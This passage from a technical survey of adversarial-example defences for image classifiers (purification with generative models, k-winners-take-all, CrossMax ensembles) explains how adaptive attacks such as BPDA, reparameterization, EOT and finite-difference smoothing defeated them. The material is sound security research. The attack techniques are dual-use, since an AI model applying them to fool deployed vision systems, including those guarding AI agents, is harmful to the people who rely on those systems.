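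Guesmi and Shafique also used finite differences to check for gradient masking. They moved the image a tiny distance in a random direction and compared the change in the loss with the change the gradient predicted. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative. But the median gradient had a length of 1.67, and in an image of 224 by 224 pixels the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of that, or 0.004. The typical error was therefore at least as large as the slope being checked.

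The comparison with other defences is also too favourable to DRIFT. The adversarially trained ResNet in the same tests kept 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT, while the ImageNet model that Reznik and colleagues used kept 62.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Guesmi and Shafique also compare their results with the certified accuracy of randomized smoothing, for example 65% against 56% at a radius of 0.5, although they caution that the two are not equivalent. All the figures for DRIFT here come from its designers' own tests.

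## Purification with generative models: making the gradient hard to compute

Purification uses a generative model trained on clean images to make an input more like a typical clean image before an ordinary classifier labels it. If a perturbation makes an image slightly less typical, purification should remove it. Pruning and resizing, by contrast, disturb every image in much the same way. The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier isn't specific to one kind of perturbation. Most purifiers take many small steps, so an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to differentiate through all of them.

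### Why many steps hinder the attacker

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Suppose each of 1,500 steps shrinks a small change in the image by 10%. The gradient then shrinks by a factor of about 10⁶⁹, and a computer that uses 32-bit numbers stores it as zero. If each step enlarges the change by 10% instead, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10⁶², which is beyond the format's limit of about 10³⁸. PGD doesn't use the gradient's overall size, so milder shrinking or growth would do no harm if it affected all directions equally. In practice, the steps stretch some directions more than others, and after many steps a few directions can dominate the gradient.

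Backpropagation also has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 steps and found that ordinary backpropagation ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked were purifiers. One of them, PixelDefend, uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so gives every image a probability. The defence works through the image greedily, looking for the most probable image within a budget ε of the input. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. It dismissed differentiating through the whole procedure because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

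BPDA avoids computing the gradient through PixelDefend. PixelDefend changes no pixel value by more than ε, so the identity function approximates it well on the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 95% on clean images. As with thermometer encoding, the approximation was useful only on the backward pass. Adding PixelDefend to the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues gave no extra robustness.

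Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. To classify an image x, the defence runs gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The method was not accurate enough on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST.

Defense-GAN's designers had attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, their attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of images against the strongest version and 30% against the weakest. A working attack with no such limit always succeeds, so the low rates suggested that the gradients were broken.

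Athalye and colleagues avoided the search with a change of variables, which they call reparameterization. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the purifier drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself is such a function, because an image that G can produce is already its own closest match. The attacker therefore searches only among generated images, by minimising over z

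‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, and the second is small when the classifier mislabels the generated image. Each step differentiates through the generator only once, so the gradient doesn't vanish or explode. The attack took 50,000 steps and less than a minute per image, and it succeeded every time. The average change was about 1.4 times as large as the change needed to fool the same network without a defence.

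These images would defeat an ideal projector, but they did not defeat Defense-GAN because its search is imperfect. Given an adversarial image G(z), the search tends to settle on some other z, so the classifier receives a different picture. The attack then fails because the condition g(h(z)) = h(z) does not hold. BPDA did better, cutting accuracy to 55% with changes up to 2.7 times the average size needed without the defence. This 55% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and it results from the search working poorly, since adversarial examples exist even among the images the generator can produce.

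### DiffPure

Diffusion models generate better images than the models behind these two defences. They learn to remove noise from images, and can turn pure noise into a picture by removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build DiffPure, which works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the input: x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise. The time t\* sets the amount. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.1, a tenth of the way to pure noise.
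2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0. Each small step removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

With a common noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t\* = 0.1. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The noise should hide the perturbation but leave the outlines of the object visible. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones. They did not prove that the two distributions match at t\*, and too much noise erases the features that distinguish the classes.

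The DiffPure paper reported 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure had 67.79% clean and 40.93% robust accuracy. Each robust figure comes from 512 images, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws (EOT).

The gradient was computed with the adjoint method because storing every denoising step would have taken too much memory. The denoising process is a differential equation that the computer solves in small steps. The adjoint method solves a second equation in the opposite direction, retracing the image's path and computing the gradient along the way, so the path does not have to be stored. The result is exact only if both numerical solutions are exact. Otherwise the retraced path drifts away from the original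 one, and the attacker gets the gradient of a slightly different calculation.

### Better gradients for the same defence

A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a version with few steps, then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from direct backpropagation.

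The choice of attack also mattered. In their tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. Their gradients also lowered the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. GDMP steers its output to stay similar to the input, which should preserve the content of the image. The steering evidently preserves the perturbation too, because GDMP kept 38.44% without it and only 6.88% with a different similarity measure.

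Checkpointing makes it possible to compute exact gradients. The computer saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step. It then works backwards, re-running and differentiating one step at a time and multiplying each result into the gradient. In tests by Du and colleagues, this kept graphics memory constant and doubled the running time. *ADBM* (2024) stresses that testing a random defence such as DiffPure also requires enough attack steps and enough draws. With 100 steps and 20 draws per step, Du and colleagues measured about 42% robust accuracy on 510 images.

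| How the attacker differentiates DiffPure (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity stand-in (BPDA), Du and colleagues | PGD | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method, Lee and Kim | PGD | 74.38% |
| Adjoint method, Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Fewer denoising steps, Lee and Kim | PGD | 46.84% |
| Exact gradient, Du and colleagues | PGD | 41.76% |

The identity stand-in broke PixelDefend but barely affects DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why by comparing purifiers on clean images. JPEG compression and simple blurring return nearly the same image, so the identity is a fair approximation of them. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even when the image has no adversarial perturbation to remove, so the identity approximates it poorly.

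On ImageNet, an attack using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 22%, compared with the 40.93% its designers reported. This test used only 100 images.

The largest drop came from a purifier built on an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number U(x) that is low for typical images. The purifier moves the image downhill, with some noise, 1,500 times:

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · noise

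Accuracy was 54.9% in earlier tests with BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained the model with a smooth activation function and measured 49.80% accuracy with BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

Because each step already contains a gradient, its derivative, I − (η²/2) · ∇²U(x), contains a second derivative (I is the identity). This makes such purifiers easy to test incorrectly. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a similar purifier, warns that a program with default settings can drop the second-order part. The derivative of each step is then just I, and an attack that looks exact is actually BPDA with the identity. The same happens without a programming mistake if the energy network is made of linear pieces, as many networks are, because its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The 6.08% therefore applies to the smooth version and does not settle how robust the original was.

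### Counting successes against a random purifier

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the same adversarial image can fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds on 40% of attempts. A test that submits it once has a 60% chance of counting the defence as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender purifies the image many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions, the attack almost always fails.

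*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests that submit an input only once understate the risk from repeated submissions. It also found a weakness in EOT, which averages gradients over different purifications. When those gradients conflict, the average may be a poor guide for all of them. The DiffHammer attack instead concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. *FlowPure* (2025) called it the strongest adaptive attack on diffusion purification at the time.

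In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenge the idea that a diffusion model pulls attacked images back towards natural ones. They argue that a gradient attack mainly targets the diffusion model itself and steers it into producing adversarial images. They attribute the defence's earlier scores to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once, and conclude that the defence "collapses" once the attacker can resubmit an image.

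Repetition can also make an attack look stronger than it is, so Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful at the first misclassification. *DiffAttack*, which in 2023 introduced an attack with an added term to disrupt the purification, reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they ran the same method and classified each image by combining 50 purifications. Their own figure of 41.76% also combines 50 purifications, and they got a similar 43.53% with only one.

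### How much robustness survives

DiffPure keeps between 42% and 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who stays within the standard budget and submits each image once. Purification helps, since an undefended network keeps none, but this accuracy is about the same as that of the network Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, and far below the 73.71% of the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues. Lee and Kim raised the figure to 55.82% by purifying each image eight times, with more noise in the later rounds, but an adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 66.01% under PGD.

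Much of the remaining robustness depends on the randomness in the denoising. In tests by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.86% when the denoising followed a fixed path, compared with 70.64% when each step added fresh noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that the purifiers evade the attack's most effective directions but cannot remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

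The generative model also has to be trained on the kind of image it purifies. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.65%. It was 37.89% with a diffusion model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Tests of newer purifiers vary in strength. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, because AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method where full gradients are infeasible, and acknowledges that the results are not exact. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average of 66.23% over three kinds of perturbation, but its attacks on the purifier use BPDA. DiffPure scores 86% under BPDA but about 42% under exact gradients, so a BPDA score is weak evidence of a purifier's real accuracy.

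Exact gradients do not guarantee a complete attack either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, and differentiates exactly through every denoising step. Running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the original attack on the second purifier had stopped too early. The researchers also raised the budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn every pixel the same grey, and the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Some of those answers may have been right by chance, but the attack was probably also missing adversarial examples.

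### Compression as purification

Image compression discards detail that people hardly notice, and it may remove a perturbation along with that detail. Learned compression models use one network to encode the image and another to rebuild it. Some are trained only to stay close to the original pixels, while others are also trained for realism and fill in plausible texture where the original has been lost, much as a diffusion model does. Learned compression takes one pass, whereas diffusion takes many, so finding its true gradients takes little computation.

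In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put several of these compression models in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked each one with its true gradients and with BPDA. For BPDA, they trained a U-Net, an ordinary image-to-image network, to imitate the compression model, and used the U-Net's gradients on the backward pass. The results are for a ResNet-50 at 4/255.

| Compression model | No attack | True gradients | U-Net stand-in |
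|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC, high realism | 61.53% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior masks its gradients almost completely. The attack with true gradients had no effect, while the attack with the stand-in brought accuracy close to zero. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made the attack no weaker, which confirmed the masking. Hyperprior's accuracy also stayed at 77.84% after 400 steps at 16/255, a budget at which the other models tested this way fell below 2%.

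Against the high-realism models, the attack with true gradients was the stronger one. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself, rather than masking, makes a defence harder to break. Even so, high-realism CRDR lost a large part of its accuracy in the ten-step attack above, and longer attacks reduced it much further. After 400 steps it kept 19.22% at 4/255 and 6.46% at 8/255. Realism did help, since the low-realism version kept 7.68% and 1.52%, but the high-realism version still lost most of its apparent robustness.

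At 16/255, the stand-in seemed to beat the true gradients on high-realism CRDR, with 7.98% accuracy against 13.93%. Räber and colleagues read this as a sign of some masking at large budgets. But their settings list 100 steps for the stand-in attack and ten for the attack with true gradients. Their longer runs allow a fairer comparison:

| Budget, high-realism CRDR | True gradients, 10 steps | True gradients, 100 steps | U-Net stand-in, 100 steps |
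|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.10% | 20.84% | 47.62% |
| 8/255 | 24.36% | 8.86% | 26.64% |
| 16/255 | 13.86% | 2.54% | 7.98% |

With equal numbers of steps, attacks using the true gradients are more effective at every budget. However, taking the gradient from CRDR at a lower realism setting than the defence used cut accuracy at 8/255 from 23.92% to 21.18%, which suggests that a little masking remains.

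If an attack works better with a stand-in's gradient than with the true one, the defense is masking its gradient. A weaker result doesn't rule out masking, because the stand-in may be a bad copy. Räber and colleagues also trained a U-Net to imitate the diffusion purifier of Lee and Kim. At 8/255, the resulting attack left accuracy at 69%, no lower than on clean images. At 64/255, it cut accuracy to 12%, but random noise of the same size cut it to 27%. They judged these two results comparable and assumed that the U-Net had failed to capture how much the purifier's outputs vary from one draw to the next. PGD with EOT and true gradients cut accuracy to about 20% on a weaker version of the purifier with nine denoising steps. That experiment covered 64 images and took two days on two high-end graphics cards.

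Repeating a compression step can mask gradients that were barely masked before. When the defense applied JPEG 50 times, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% if the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% if the attacker differentiated through only one. When the defense applied JPEG once, accuracy was 5.50%. The extra 49 rounds therefore added almost no robustness. They lengthened the chain of derivatives, and the attacker could leave them out when computing the gradient, as Lee and Kim did with most of DiffPure's denoising steps.

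Purification does not seem to make adversarially trained networks more robust either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure did, but they used adjoint gradients for the attack. Lee and Kim tested the same combination with direct backpropagation, and accuracy fell from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% with it. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and all eleven became less accurate on clean images and under attack.

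## k-winners-take-all: making the model discontinuous on purpose

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) changed the classifier itself rather than adding purification steps in front of it. They made its output jump when the image changes slightly, with the stated aim of defeating gradient attacks. Earlier studies had suggested that an accurate classifier will always have adversarial examples, so they tried to make those examples hard to find instead of removing them.

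### How the activation works

A neural network passes each layer's outputs through an activation function before the next layer uses them. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

The designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ, and a layer with N outputs keeps γN of them, rounded down. Xiao and colleagues mainly used ratios of 0.1 and 0.2.

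For example, a layer might have five outputs and k = 2. The next layer multiplies the five values by the weights 1, 2, −3, 1 and 1 and adds the results to get a score. A tiny change in the image lowers the second output by 0.015 and raises the third by the same amount.

| | Five values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs before the change | 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.10, −0.30 | |
| After k-WTA | 0.90, 0.52, 0, 0, 0 | 1.94 |
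| Outputs after the change | 0.90, 0.505, 0.515, 0.10, −0.30 | |
| After k-WTA | 0.90, 0, 0.515, 0, 0 | −0.65 |

With ReLU, the same change would have lowered the score only from 0.54 to 0.47. With k-WTA, the third output replaces the second among the winners, and the score drops by about 2.6. Nearly all of this drop happens when the two outputs are equal, at 0.51. The jump there is the difference between their weights times their common value, (−3 − 2) × 0.51 = −2.55.

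The jump can't be predicted from the gradient. Before the swap, the third output is switched off, so the gradient reflects only the small fall in the second output and implies a 0.03 drop in the score. If the third weight were +3 instead of −3, the gradient would imply the same drop, but the score would rise by about 0.5.

### The designers' case

Xiao and colleagues argued that earlier defences hid a gradient that attackers could still approximate, whereas k-WTA destroys the gradient. They knew of no smooth function that could approximate k-WTA in a BPDA attack. Even if one existed, they wrote, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would quickly accumulate.

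Strictly speaking, the gradient is undefined only at the jumps. Between them the network is linear and has an ordinary gradient, so the defence works only if the jumps are so close together that this gradient soon becomes useless. Their first theorem addresses this for a single layer with random weights and m inputs. Making an image uniformly brighter does not change the winners, so the theorem considers only the part of a change that is at right angles to the image. Let β be the squared length of that part divided by the squared length of the image. If the number of units in the layer is at least of the order of

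(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every input at that distance or further has a different set of winners. In wider layers, smaller changes are therefore enough to cause a jump.

The guarantee does not cover networks of ordinary size. For a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values around 0.5, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a β of about 0.004. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound is only 1, the layer would need more than 100 million units, while the first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536. Jumps can be dense in narrower layers too, but the evidence for that is the researchers' very jagged plots of the loss.

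Jumps could also disrupt training, which needs a usable gradient with respect to the weights. A second theorem shows that in a wide enough layer, different training images have entirely separate sets of winners, provided no image is just a brighter copy of another. Training can then adjust the weights for one image without affecting the others. The theorem applies when k stays fixed as the layer grows. With a fixed ratio of 0.1, each image uses a tenth of the units, so at most ten images can have entirely separate winners, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

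Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the sets overlap in practice. They argued that a weight update still changes the winners for only a few images, so the jumps nearly vanish when training adds up the loss over many images. Their networks trained, although slowly at low ratios. To reach a ratio of 0.1, they usually trained at 0.2 first and lowered it in small steps.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, with γ = 0.1. The transfer attack used examples made on a different network, a VGG19. The last column gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

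| Training and activation | Clean | 40-step PGD | Transfer attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 62.6% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 71.0% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 73.4% | 50.7% |

Xiao and colleagues found that transfer attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, even when they made the examples on a separately trained copy of the network. They took this as a sign that k-WTA did not have the weakness that Athalye and colleagues had found in other defences, which were easier to fool with attacks that did not use their gradients. But they did not try attacks that query the defended model and use its answers to guide the search, an omission that turned out to matter. *Beware the Black-Box* also describes their transfer test as weak.

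### Finding a direction across the jumps

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues included k-WTA in a wider survey of defences, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they moved an image in a random direction, the model's scores stayed almost constant for a short distance, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. Several jumps occurred within a change of 0.1%.

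An invented example with one pixel shows how an attacker can get past such jumps. The loss is 1 at the original image. Each time the pixel gets brighter by 1/255, the loss falls gradually by 0.2 but also jumps up once by 0.3, so it rises by 0.1 overall.

| Change to the pixel, in 255ths | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Gradient per 1/255 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

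FGSM follows the gradient to −8, where the loss is lowest. An attacker who instead uses a finite difference, comparing the loss at the two ends, gets a slope of (1.8 − 0.2)/16 = +0.1, whose sign gives the correct direction. The finite difference includes the jumps that the gradient leaves out.

In a real network the jumps vary in size and direction, so one comparison is unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations at each step, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 8/255. A standard finite-difference estimate for M perturbations, arranged in M/2 opposite pairs, is

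g(x) = (1/σ²M) · Σⱼ δⱼ · [L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ)]

If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the pair moves the gradient estimate towards δ. Over many pairs, the random jumps largely cancel, leaving the pixel changes that consistently raise the loss. The result approximates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image moves only a few of those copies across any given jump, so the average changes gradually even though the loss itself does not.

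The attack needs many samples because every pair perturbs all 3,072 pixel values at once. If the underlying trend is linear, every pixel value matters equally, and we ignore noise from the jumps, the estimate has the right sign for about 96% of the pixel values with 10,000 pairs, but only about 59% with 150 pairs.

Running PGD for 100 steps with these smoothed gradients took about two million model evaluations per image. The attack cut the adversarially trained k-WTA network's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%, and the ordinarily trained network's from 13.1% to 0%.

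The longer version of the paper gives a formula that averages the gradients at the perturbed points. This may be a misprint, because the conference version describes finite differences. The two methods are equivalent for a continuous loss but not for one with jumps. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is −0.2 on every stretch between jumps, so averaging it over any number of points still gives −0.2.

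Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, averaged gradients over nearby images. With 100 steps, their attack lowered the accuracy of a k-WTA network on CIFAR-10 from 48.2% to 30.7%, so local gradients still contain some useful information. The network stayed far more accurate than it did under the finite-difference attack, possibly because averaging gradients misses the jumps, although the two studies also used different settings. They also point out that EOT alone would not help against a defence like k-WTA, which makes no random draws.

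*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, repeats the break on five images. One version of PGD fooled the network on none of them. Another version, which keeps the most damaging image it finds instead of the last one, fooled it on two. An attack that used 300 samples per step to smooth the gradients fooled it on four.

### Why the defended network was worse than the baseline

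The adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy in tests by k-WTA's designers, and Mądry and colleagues' network still keeps about 44% under AutoAttack. Adding k-WTA therefore removed almost all of the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

Xiao and colleagues trained the network against eight steps of PGD, but the jumps made that attack ineffective, so training rarely included the perturbations that would harm the network. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way, but the network that used it still kept 30% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps create new adversarial examples, because the scores can fluctuate enough to change the label even where a smooth network would classify the input correctly with high confidence.

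A stronger training attack might fix the first problem, but the smoothed attack is far too slow to use in training. Eight steps with 20,000 samples each would take 160,000 evaluations per training image on every pass through the data.

### Could hard computation ever protect a classifier?

k-WTA made the attacker do much more work, but two million evaluations of a small network are affordable. Cryptography also relies on making attacks expensive. Someone with unlimited computing power could break most encryption by trying every key, and people trust it because nobody can do that in practice.

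Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same sense. They call a classifier computationally robust if no efficient attacker can fool it much more often than a set rate, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget, which is the number of bits the attacker may change. An attacker is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

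They built such a classifier from digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is believed to be infeasible. The construction starts with any classifier h that attackers can fool:

1. For each input x, the process that produces the data creates a new pair of keys and signs x.
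2. It attaches the short signature and the public key to x, with the key written in an error-correcting code, which still gives the right key after many bits have changed.
3. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x). Otherwise it rejects the input.

An attacker who changes x must forge a valid signature for the new version. Swapping in a key whose private half the attacker knows would take more changes to the code than the budget allows, and changing only the signature does not change h(x). An efficient attacker therefore gains almost nothing over the classifier's ordinary error rate. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one fits, so the adversarial examples of h still exist.

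A second construction works without rejecting inputs. Each input carries many copies of a signature, and its label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 within the budget, because that requires corrupting every copy. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature, which efficient attackers can almost never do. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge one, and can therefore fool the classifier on every input labelled 0, which is half of them.

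A real image classifier would need the same kind of proof, showing that anyone who could efficiently find adversarial examples could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. The problem would have to be hard for nearly every test image, and the attacker's work would have to grow much faster than the defender's as the system gets larger. Xiao and colleagues proved only that winners change often, which does not rule out an efficient search such as the smoothed attack.

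The signature construction does not transfer easily to photographs. It detects tampering with a file after someone trustworthy has signed it, but h remains as easy to fool as before. It offers no protection if the attacker alters an object before the camera records it, or supplies the whole file and so can create the keys too. Garg and colleagues left open whether a natural task such as image classification could have computational robustness.

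They also proved a converse. If a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and its data and distances are efficient to compute, then some problems in NP are hard on average. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.) So proving such a gap without unproved assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied a smaller advantage. They proved that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders or a defence that withstands all attackers, provided the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. The defence may flag suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly, and the attack is not limited to small perturbations. The theorem does not establish which of the two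 exists for image classification. If it is the defence, stopping attackers who can perform a million operations could take a defender about a trillion.

### Does blocking attacks stop a network from learning?

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that targeted white-box attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, use the same gradient that trains the network, so blocking them would prevent the network from learning.

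The formal part of the paper covers only defensive distillation. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, and on a distilled network the derivatives of that loss with respect to the logits (predicted probability minus label) are almost zero. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. That label has a predicted probability near 0, so the derivative with respect to its logit is close to −1.

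By the same formula, the derivative for the true label's logit is close to +1 in a targeted attack. Changing the label in an ordinary cross-entropy loss therefore gives an attacker the same derivatives that Carlini and Wagner obtained by using the logits directly, which is enough to get past distillation. Katzir and Elovici confirmed this on a two-class version of MNIST with a distillation temperature of 30. FGSM failed on most images, while its targeted version succeeded.

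The step from distillation to learning in general is informal. Katzir and Elovici compare a targeted attack to retraining the network with its labels rearranged. In both cases the network's answer counts as wrong, so the loss must produce a strong gradient. It does so at the logits, but below them the two gradients differ. Training depends on how the logits change with the weights, while an attack depends on how they change with the pixels, so a defence can spoil the attack's gradient without spoiling the one used for training. Thermometer encoding sets the derivative with respect to the pixels to zero, and k-WTA makes it useless beyond a tiny distance, yet both kinds of network learned to classify clean images well.

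Adversarial training is a different kind of counterexample, because it leaves the gradient usable and lowers the number of images on which any attack succeeds. Katzir and Elovici also suggest avoiding their dilemma by training a network normally and then impeding its ability to learn without harming its accuracy. That would stop attacks that need the gradient, but the finite-difference attack on k-WTA needs only the loss, which an attacker can calculate from the model's output probabilities.

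## Ensemble everything everywhere: a voting rule that hid the gradient

k-WTA sorted the outputs inside each layer of a network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) sorted class scores instead. Their defence reads a set of scores from each of many layers and combines them with a voting rule called CrossMax, which ignores extreme votes. In their tests it rivalled the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Other researchers then computed gradients on a copy of the defence that averaged the scores, and most of the measured robustness disappeared.

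### Noisy copies and a vote from every layer

The input stage imitates the human eye, whose constant, tiny involuntary movements give the brain a stream of slightly different views to classify. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts the copy by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then stacks the copies into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, three to six times the standard perturbation budget.

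The classifier is a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on these stacks. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer, so each layer produces its own score for every class.

The defense uses predictions from earlier layers because ordinary attacks barely affect them. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of a ResNet-152, the probability of the wrong class rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on an early or middle layer mainly fooled other layers at a similar depth. These results show that errors transfer poorly between distant layers, but each attack targeted a single layer, so they don't show whether one perturbation can fool many layers when the attacker targets them together.

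### CrossMax on a small table

Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker win by pushing one layer's score very high. CrossMax borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an extravagant bid does not set the price. The rule has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives that class.
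3. For each class, take the third-highest of the remaining values. (For separate networks of equal quality, the rule takes the median.)

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest final value. In this invented example, five layers score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has already fooled the fifth.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
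| 3 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The average picks "cat" because of one extreme score. After the two subtractions, CrossMax picks "dog":

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −11.0 | −11.5 |
| Third-highest | −2.0 | 0 | −3.5 |

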